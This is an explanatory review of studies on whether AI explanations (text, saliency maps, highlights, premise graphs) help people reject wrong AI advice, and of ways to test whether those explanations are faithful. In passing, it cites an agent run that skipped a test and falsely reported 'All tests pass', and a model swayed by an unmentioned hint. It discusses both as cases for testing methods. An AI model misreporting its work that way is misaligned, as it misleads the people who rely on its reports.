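| Wrong | Good | Misleading | The AI suggests bleeding in the lungs and explains it well. People agree with the mistake. |
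| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | The AI suggests a partly collapsed lung and explains it badly. People notice the mistake. |

In the convincing and revealing cases, the quality of the explanation is a good clue to whether the advice is right. Having both text and map helped most in these cases, with accuracy 4.5 points higher than with the map alone, 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Accuracy with text alone was an estimated 76.5%, which puts accuracy with both at about 84%. The advantage of having both was also the result that held up best after correction for multiple comparisons.

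In the confusing and misleading cases, the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. Kayser and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with both, although the second drop was not quite significant. They conclude that people would generally have done better here with no explanation.

Text users reacted less to the quality of the explanation. They were less likely to reject correct advice because it was poorly explained, but they also missed the warning when wrong advice was poorly explained. Maps were better at alerting participants to wrong advice. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated the map as more useful the less sense it made.

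A warning of this kind depends on the AI explaining itself badly when it is wrong. The model in this study usually did, as the radiologists gave much lower scores to its explanations of wrong advice. It was also a modest model, with a design from 2022 and a score of 0.75 on a standard measure of classification where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A current model may write a fluent and mostly accurate explanation for a wrong diagnosis, which would mislead radiologists instead of warning them. Later studies have used newer models for other tasks, but those described below did not repeat the X-ray comparison.

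### How persuasive text can be

Text explanations also caused over-reliance in an experiment with no pictures. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims, half of them false, came from a collection written to fool people. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons". Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on those passages. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

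| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right less than half the time. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything odd. Some said the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and others said they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

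Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce over-reliance. One group saw ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, and another saw the explanation together with the passages. Both methods reduced over-reliance, but neither group was more accurate than people who had only the passages. The opposing arguments could be weak. For example, ChatGPT argued against the claim about Neptune partly by saying that the planet's 14 moons contradicted "more than 13".

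In a larger experiment with a newer model, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which errors readers notice in such text. For *Critical or Compliant?*, they showed each of 800 people one image with a short scenario, an AI's moral judgement of it and an explanation of that judgement. GPT-4V wrote the explanations, and the researchers edited some of them to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of explanations that had none.

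People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the AI and were less likely to report an error. Agreement may have made people less careful, or spotting an error may have made them agree less. The effect of wording is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the AI. Moral questions have no settled answers, so the results are better evidence about careless reading than about accepting wrong advice.

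### Highlights that made people faster and less careful

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether adding highlights to text helps people spot wrong answers. They used Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model tags the facts it takes from the question. They chose 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the highlights. Each of 63 students then judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain. They had up to two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

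| Format | Average time | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 47.3 s | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Plain text | 62.4 s | 78.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students were 24% faster and accepted more of the right answers, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% with plain text. They were both readier to accept answers in general and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 39 percentage points, compared with 51 points with plain text.

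Some of the wrong answers students accepted show how this can happen. In one, the model had to work out how long a fog bank would take to cover a city. It highlighted the right numbers and set up the right multiplication, 17 × 241, but gave the result as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, it had to count a player's field goals in the last quarter of a football game. It highlighted two and missed the third, which came later in the passage. A student who checked only the highlighted parts would have found nothing wrong with either answer.

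Nguyen and colleagues recorded a rejection whenever a student ran out of time, which may exaggerate the differences. Plain-text readers were slower and probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have counted as a mistake if the answer was right and as a correct response if it was wrong.

### The error rate at which highlights stop helping

Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, which is far more than most users would put up with. To find the effect at other error rates, the gain on right answers has to be weighed against the loss on wrong ones:

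```
gain on right answers:  84.48 − 78.82 =  5.66 points
loss on wrong answers:  72.21 − 54.83 = 17.38 points

break-even:  (1 − e) × 5.66 = e × 17.38
             e = 5.66 / (5.66 + 17.38) = 0.246
```

By these figures, highlights improve people's overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about a quarter of the time, and reduce it if the AI is wrong more often. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions. On most of these sets, the models answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. They estimated that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average, partly because the models make slightly fewer mistakes when they write highlights. On a set of questions about spatial relations, where the models were right only 47% to 72% of the time, they estimated that highlights would lower people's accuracy by 2.2 points.

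The break-even point is calculated as if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Readers with highlights would reject about 140 right answers and accept about 45 wrong ones, while readers with plain text would reject about 191 right answers and accept about 28 wrong ones. With highlights, then, readers would reject about 51 fewer right answers but accept about 17 more wrong ones. Plain text is better if acting on a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The harm could easily be that lopsided for a medical dose, but for a trivia question the time saved might matter more.

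The figure of 25% is also very uncertain, because the students varied so much. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is about 12 points for the gain on right answers and 13 for the loss on wrong ones. The loss is probably real, but the gain could be chance. If there is no real gain, highlights would save time but never improve accuracy.

The same calculation explains why Si and colleagues found so little overall difference between explanations and passages. Readers did 8 points better with ChatGPT's explanations than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points worse when it was wrong, so the two would be equally helpful at an error rate of about 30%. ChatGPT's actual rate was 22%. Compared with no help at all, the explanations would help overall up to an error rate of about 65%, so whether to show one depends a great deal on what the reader would have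 had instead.

### Studies without a clear winner

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), by a different group from the one behind ReasonDiag, compared text and pictures in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 received a written explanation, and another received an image with the important areas highlighted and labelled.

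Across all six groups, the AI was wrong in 486 of 2,160 cases. People had been right on their own in 203 of these, but switched to a wrong answer in 94 (46%) after seeing its advice. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they corrected themselves at a similar rate, 42%.

The study gives only weak support for either format and does not clearly show which did better. The abstract lists written explanations among the kinds of support that raised accuracy. The results section instead reports a significant gain for visual explanations, then also lists them among the kinds of support without one. Engagement with the task rose significantly with written explanations (p = 0.049) but not with visual ones (p = 0.776). However, these tests compare each group with its own earlier behaviour, not with the other group, and the result for written explanations is only just significant.

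Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that format had only a limited effect on how people understood an algorithm. They interviewed 30 people about a system designed for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances. Everyone saw the same flowchart, with further details given in written comments, in conversation with a researcher, or behind buttons on a web page. The group with written comments had the most trouble understanding, and some complained about the amount of text. Only one of the 20 people in the other two groups would have preferred text.

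This study can't show whether any of the formats reduces over-reliance, because all three included a diagram and participants discussed whether the system's decisions were fair, a question with no agreed answer. One man in the text group called a classification fair because it matched his own opinion. He had found the explanation hard to follow, and he seems to have agreed with the result instead of assessing it.

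### What people preferred

At the end of the X-ray study, participants ranked the four versions of the AI.

| Format | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 39% | 2% | 42.8 s |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40% | 9% | 43.1 s |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14% | 48% | 36.0 s |
| Map | 3.11 | 7% | 41% | 39.6 s |

On average, participants ranked text best and the map worst, although people with the map were better at rejecting wrong advice. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, when the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose between these two formats by asking its doctors would probably choose text, which made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

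Participants' preferences did reflect, to some extent, which explanations helped them. The combination of text and map, which gave the best results when explanation quality matched the advice, was ranked first slightly more often than text alone. Participants also tended to rate an explanation as more useful in cases they had judged correctly, and this link was about equally strong for all formats. The main problem was that they rated text higher whether or not it had helped.

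In the meal-planning study, people who had to do more work, by estimating the AI's confidence or answering questions about its suggestions, gave lower ratings for trust and comfort than those who read an explanation. The visual explanations made the AI seem more reliable but did not measurably increase people's engagement. This is worrying because a user who feels reassured but pays no more attention is likely to miss an error.

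Kayser and colleagues also cite Hase and colleagues' *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), which found no correlation between the explanations people preferred and how well they could predict a model's behaviour.

### Why a map helped and coloured text did not

The X-ray and highlighting studies seem to contradict each other. Both added visual emphasis to a written explanation. Compared with people given text alone, people given the map in the X-ray study were better at rejecting wrong advice, while people given coloured highlights in the other study were worse.

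One possible reason is that the highlights were produced differently. The map was a computed highlight, produced separately from the text, so the two could disagree. If the text described cloudiness at the base of the lung and the map highlighted the shoulder, a doctor would have reason to doubt the suggestion. The coloured tags were declared highlights, which the model wrote along with the answer. They repeated what was in the text and looked equally neat whether the answer was right or wrong. This would also explain the difference in time. Students with highlights were much faster than those with plain text, perhaps because the colours led them to check less. Doctors with text and map took about as long as those with text alone.

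Expertise probably matters as well. A map is a useful warning only to someone who knows where pneumonia should appear. Many of the people who checked claims for Si and colleagues had no such knowledge. The students in the highlighting study could have done the arithmetic, but they had little time and nothing to write on. Even in medicine, a picture alone doesn't reliably help. Kayser and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of chest X-rays with different results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues found that visual explanations improved diagnosis by doctors who were not specialists in the task. Tang and colleagues, in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, found no improvement from maps that showed where a nodule was suspected.

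A visual explanation also has to suit the task. A saliency map lies on top of the X-ray, so a doctor can compare the coloured area directly with the evidence. In the visual puzzles, the graphs that Wang and colleagues tested had no such link to the image, and made people less likely to correct a wrong answer. The coloured tags did link the answer to the question, but in the fog example the mistake was in a multiplication that no tag covered.

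## How emphasis misleads and how to test for it

The fog example shows that a picture can mislead even if everything in it is true, because readers also respond to its emphasis, omissions and arrangement.

### Misleading pictures of a true argument

In the version of the tile question where a colleague's note suggests 60, the note could lead the model to convert 120 inches to 12 feet without the model ever mentioning the note.

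A highlight on "six-inch" would stress a detail that did not matter, because the model copied the tile size correctly. A reader who starts there wastes time and may conclude that the tile size caused the problem. A highlight on "The tiles are white" would do less harm, because it would look wrong at once.

A premise graph of the model's reasoning would have no box for the note, even though the note mattered. Readers can easily miss such an omission when the rest of the graph fits together. Attribution graphs also omit some influences because of pruning, and their error nodes stand for influences that nobody can identify.

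Arrows and positions can suggest relations that don't exist. If a model calculates a width and a length separately, but software draws an arrow from each step to the next, the length appears to depend on the width. Placing the width to the left of the length can give the same impression without an arrow.

Marking some parts of a picture can also make the unmarked parts look correct. If a tool colours a faulty conversion red, a reader may assume that it has checked and approved everything else. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, interviewed 18 people who had tried a browser extension that uses a language model to highlight fallacies in online comments. One said that users might "think just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate".

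Lim and colleagues connect this remark to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some claims make unlabelled claims seem more accurate than they are. One person's worry doesn't show how often readers make this mistake, but text the extension leaves unhighlighted can still be wrong, because it looks for only five kinds of fallacy, with an average accuracy of 84%, and doesn't check facts. Another participant noticed unsupported statements that it had not highlighted. ReasonDiag marks doubtful steps generously to avoid such misses, which causes many false alarms, and it still misses some errors.

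Lim and colleagues suggest hiding the highlights until people have read the text, perhaps with a short delay between asking for the highlights and seeing them. They have not tested this, and they warn that people may then stick to their first impressions.

### Do pictures persuade by appearance alone?

If people trusted an answer more just because it came with a picture, even an accurate picture could do harm. McCabe and Castel (2008) tested whether brain images have this effect. In one experiment, people rated made-up news articles about brain research that had a brain image, a bar graph or no image. In another, people read a BBC article about using brain scans to detect criminals. Those who also saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

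The result became famous, but later experiments did not support it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with the BBC article ten times, with a total of 1,971 people. When they added the original data to their own, the effect shrank to 0.07 points, with a margin of error that reached down to zero.

Neuroscience language had a clearer effect than the image. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people rated bad explanations of scientific findings with or without such language, and it raised the ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The two effects aren't directly comparable, because the BBC article already contained neuroscience language, which may have left the image little to add.

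In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) gave people a short text about a drug for preventing colds. Some of them also saw a bar chart of two numbers from the text. In one experiment, 28 of the 29 people with the chart said the drug worked, compared with 21 of the 31 without it. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts persuade because people associate them with science.

In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) proposed another explanation, that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked. Larkin and Simon's distinction applies here, because the text and the chart held the same information but the chart may have been easier to use. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking people, about half an hour later, by what percentage the drug reduced illness. But the right answer was the only round number in the text, so people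 could remember it without understanding it.

Dragicevic and Jansen asked a question that people could not answer from memory. Of 20 people who would otherwise have caught a cold, how many would still catch one with the drug? In their first experiment, the drug cut the share of people who fell ill from 87% to 47%, so the best answer was 11:

```
20 × 47 / 87 = 10.8
```

Four experiments with 623 people produced no evidence that the chart made the drug more convincing. In the first, 87% of people who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who didn't. In the fourth, people who saw the chart were less convinced. The chart seemed to help understanding a little, though. The average error was 35% smaller with the chart in the first experiment, but the difference in the other three was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The text in the first experiment spelled out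 its numbers as words. In the others, the version without a chart repeated them as digits, which may have removed the chart's advantage.

Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why the original effect disappeared. They argue that researchers can't show that a chart biases people without also testing whether it helps people understand the data. Similarly, if people trust an answer more when it comes with a graph, the graph didn't necessarily mislead them, because it may have helped them understand the argument better.

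Evidence is mixed on whether a photograph can make a claim seem true without supporting it. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) gives an example: people judge the claim "The Mona Lisa has no eyebrows" true more often when it appears next to a photograph of someone looking at the painting from a distance, although the photograph is no evidence about eyebrows. The paper reports that the effect persisted in a second session 48 hours later. But Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, found no such bias either immediately or after 48 hours.

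The effect, if it is real, has two main explanations. Newman and Schwarz, in *Misinformed by images*, say that an image can make a message easier to process, and so easier to accept. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) add that people may take a related photograph as an attempt to offer evidence, since there would be no other reason to show it. They note that clearly unrelated photographs have no effect, but that existing research can't easily separate the two explanations.

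The second explanation would be more worrying for AI errors, because a saliency map or premise graph is explicitly presented as evidence, while a decorative photograph only suggests it. The studies of brain images and charts give little reason to think that a picture's mere presence persuades people. False content in a picture is a separate danger, and software can check for some kinds of it without involving readers.

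### Randomising the model's weights

A saliency map should depend on the model it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if the map hardly changes, it reflects the photograph more than the network.

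Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which draws crisp outlines, failed because its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained network. Guided backpropagation is the finer method that Selvaraju and colleagues combined with Grad-CAM to show the cat's stripes, and the combination also failed.

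One way to compare the two maps is to rank the parts of the input by importance in each and calculate the rank correlation. With *n* parts, and with *d* for the difference between a part's two ranks, the formula is

```
ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))
```

Suppose a highlighting method ranks four parts of the tile prompt in this order: the numbers of tiles, the note, the advice about units, and the colour of the tiles. When the model's weights are replaced with random ones, only the last two parts change places. Each moves by one rank, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The highlight has barely changed although the model no longer works, which is a bad sign for the method. But the evidence is weak, because two random orders of four parts would agree at least this well one time in six, so a real test needs more parts or many prompts.

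In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld disputed what the test shows, arguing that some of the failures came from the choice of task rather than the methods. For example, if a picture contains one object on a blank background, almost any map will highlight the object, whatever the model's weights are.

Binder and colleagues raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). A map of meaningless noise can easily score well, because nothing in it stays the same. When researchers randomise only the upper layers, strong signals from the lower layers still tend to have a large effect on the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape.

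Randomisation is now best used as a first check, because a map that changes under it may still be wrong. If a map doesn't change, that needs explaining. Walker and Ewetz, who work on highlights for language models, rely mainly on deletion to measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for their X-ray study because it was widely used and an earlier comparison had found it the most accurate of the common methods for medical images. That comparison measured accuracy by agreement with areas that radiologists had outlined, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM by eye with four related methods.

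The test also requires access to the weights, which users of closed models don't have. And it can't assess declared highlights, because a language model with random weights would write gibberish instead of tags.

### Deleting the highlight, then keeping nothing else

Deletion is a more direct test. If the highlighted part of a prompt produced the answer, the answer should become less likely without it. If that part was also enough to produce the answer, the answer should stay likely when the model sees nothing else. This gives two scores:

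```
deletion score = P(answer, whole prompt) − P(answer, highlight removed)

keep-only loss = P(answer, whole prompt) − P(answer, highlight alone)
```

Researchers usually call these measures *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. A good highlight has a high deletion score and a low keep-only loss.

Neither score means much without a comparison. Suppose a model gives the answer 60 a probability of 0.90, and a highlight covers a few words about the tiles. Removing those words lowers the probability to 0.85, so the deletion score is 0.05. Removing the same number of random words instead lowers it to 0.84, for a score of 0.06. The highlighted words affected the probability no more than random words did, so the highlight doesn't explain the answer.

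A single random selection could give a misleading result, especially if it includes part of the note. The tester should therefore repeat the deletion with perhaps 100 random selections and compare their effects with the effect of deleting the highlighted words. If 60 of them lower the probability by 0.05 or more, the highlighted words matter no more than a typical random selection.

Here are both scores for that highlight and for a highlight on the colleague's note. The figures for keeping only one part are also invented, as are all the figures for the note.

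| Part tested | Probability without it | Deletion score | Probability with it alone | Keep-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words about the tiles | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Colleague's note | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Deletion alone can miss influences that duplicate each other, so it helps to use both scores. If two colleagues had each suggested 60, the model would probably still answer 60 with only one of their notes. A highlight on that note would therefore have a small keep-only loss, even if its deletion score was near zero.

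A highlight with several shades ranks the parts of the prompt, and deletion can test the whole ranking. Walker and Ewetz remove the top-ranked sentence, then the next one as well, and so on, and measure the probability of the original output each time. They plot the results as a curve and calculate the area beneath it. Suppose that the probability starts at 0.90 and that removing three sentences in order takes it to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The average height of the curve is

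```
(0.65 + 0.25 + 0.075) / 3 = 0.325
```

where each number in brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. A worse ranking might give 0.85, 0.60 and 0.05, for an average height of 0.64. The lower figure is better because the answer loses its support sooner.

### Adding text that should not matter

A tester can also add something irrelevant and see whether the highlight falls on it. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of school maths problems. They scored the highlights by the fraction of original sentences that got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the emphasis. With four original sentences, an equal share is 0.25, so the accepted range is 0.125 to 0.375. If the sentences got 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, only two would be in range, and the score would be 0.5.

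No combination of model and method tested averaged more than 0.64 on this measure, and the best methods differed from those in the deletion test. On the model Qwen 3 8B, with influence traced through the reasoning, leave-one-out scoring did better than a gradient method on deletion (0.154 against 0.196, where lower is better) but covered a smaller share of the sentences (0.425 against 0.580). So the highlights that best matched what a person would need for the problem were not the ones that best tracked the model's output.

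The inserted words have no content, which makes the test too easy in one respect. A sentence like "The tiles are white" would be harder to dismiss. Irrelevant details can influence a model, so the tester would first have to delete the sentence and check that the answer's probability doesn't change. If the probability does change, a highlight on the sentence is correct.

### Why deletion can give a false result

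Deletion can produce inputs that no one would write. If a tester removes the measurements from the tile question, it might read "A floor is wide and long. What is its area?" The probability the model assigns to 60 would fall, partly because the model lacks the numbers and partly because the text is strange. Only the part of the drop caused by the missing numbers shows that they mattered.

In their tests, Walker and Ewetz replace the removed sentences with markers that normally signal the end of a text. The model would rarely see these in the middle of a prompt. ReAGent, one of the scoring methods they compare, avoids this problem by having a second model suggest words that fit naturally, but the new words may also affect the answer. If "A colleague thinks the answer is 60" becomes "A colleague thinks the answer is 45", the test compares two hints. "A colleague likes the tiles" would be a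 better replacement because it removes the hint but keeps the sentence similar.

Random deletions only partly guard against this problem. They also produce odd text, but removing a few scattered words may damage the grammar less than removing a whole phrase, so the random selections should be phrases of about the same length as the highlighted ones. If deletion and replacement lead to different conclusions, the tester can't be sure that the highlighted words mattered.

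The keep-only test is usually worse in this respect because it removes most of the prompt. A fragment such as "six-inch tiles" contains no question, so the tester has to keep the question in every version.

### Changing a node and running the model again

A premise graph implies something more specific than a highlight does. The tile graph implies that the model got 60 because it used 12 feet as the length, so correcting 12 to 10 should change the answer to 50. To test this, someone can keep the model's reasoning up to the conversion, replace 12 with 10, delete everything after that number and let the model continue.

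Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the test needs several runs with the change and several without it:

```
rerun effect = share answering 50 after the change
               − share answering 50 without the change
```

If 18 of 20 edited runs give 50 and only 1 of 20 unedited runs gives 50, the effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If most of the edited runs still give 60, the conversion did not determine the answer, but the note may have.

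Correcting the length from 12 to 10 doesn't fully test whether the model uses it, because the model might have returned to 50 anyway once nothing in its reasoning contradicted the right answer. Changing 12 to 11 is more informative. A model that uses the written length should then answer 55, and nothing else would lead it to that answer. But 11 is also a mistake, so the model may correct it to 10 and answer 50 even if it was using the written length.

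A successful rerun shows that the step mattered and that the model used it roughly as the graph suggests, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete. The note may have led the model to write 12, and editing the conversion would hide this because the edit replaces the number that the note influenced.

A tester can look for missing parts by changing things that the graph treats as irrelevant. If the tester deletes the note, reruns the model from the beginning, and gets 50 instead of 60, the graph lacks an important cause. Similarly, if changing the width changes the length, the graph lacks an arrow. These tests can only find omissions that someone thinks to check for.

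The same method works for agents. In the flooring run, the tester could replace the command at event 4 with one that runs both test files, then let the agent continue in a copy of the original environment. If the agent reports a failed test and goes back to the code, that is some evidence for the dashed line from the skipped test to the false claim. If it still writes "All tests pass", the line is probably wrong. Testing every inferred edge this way would take many extra runs, and actions such as deleting a database would be safe to repeat only in a test copy.

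### A fair test with readers

A picture can pass all these tests and still be useless to readers, so it also needs to be tested with them. A fair test includes both right and wrong AI answers, a text version with the same content, and some deliberately wrong pictures.

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, researchers can measure both kinds of mistake equally well. But readers who notice that half the answers are wrong may become unusually suspicious. Kayser and colleagues had the AI give correct advice 70% of the time to get enough wrong suggestions to study without making the AI look too unreliable. Researchers can also test a second group of readers with a realistic share of errors to see whether they are less careful.

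The text has to include everything in the picture. For the tile graph, that means the five values, the steps that rely on each one, and any mark that 12 feet is faulty. It should also have clear headings and any buttons or colours the graph has. Otherwise a difference in the results could come from the graph's extra information or controls.

Researchers can test whether readers use a picture's content by including some deliberately wrong pictures, with a version for each kind of misleading emphasis. One graph could mark the width in red even though it is correct. Another could omit the arrow from 12 feet to the area, a third could add an arrow from the width to the length, and a fourth could mark a harmless step and leave the real mistake unmarked. For some right answers, the picture should mark a sound step as faulty. Researchers should not tell readers in advance which pictures are wrong,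 but should tell them afterwards.

Here is how the results might look, with invented figures:

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Accurate picture | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Wrong picture | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

The difference between the two acceptance rates shows how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, wrong pictures hurt readers' judgment more than accurate pictures help it. This would mean that readers rely on what the picture shows, so its accuracy matters a great deal. If both kinds of picture had produced the same results, readers would not have been using the details. If both had led readers to accept more answers, right and wrong, that would suggest that people trust the look of a graph.

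Researchers can't tell from acceptance alone what readers misunderstood, so they should also ask readers to name the faulty step and say what it affected. To detect an omission, they can ask about what the picture leaves out. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) does this with charts that have persuasive captions. In one scenario, the caption called a country's pandemic protocol "one of the most effective", although the country was in the middle of the full dataset. Participants estimated its position on a scale from 0 to 100, so an answer far above 50 would suggest that the chart or its caption had misled them. Readers of the tile graph could similarly estimate how likely it is that something it doesn't show affected the answer.

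Small studies can't measure these differences well. Researchers need about 290 independent judgments in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 80% to 70% in the share of right answers accepted, at the usual 5% significance level. They need more if each person makes several judgments, because one person's answers tend to be alike. Kayser and colleagues used pilot studies and a simulation to decide how many people to recruit.

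Their selection of cases is also a good model. From 160 examples the radiologists had rated, they chose 80 that covered the full range of explanation quality. They also required a three-minute break between formats to reduce the effect of tiredness on the results.
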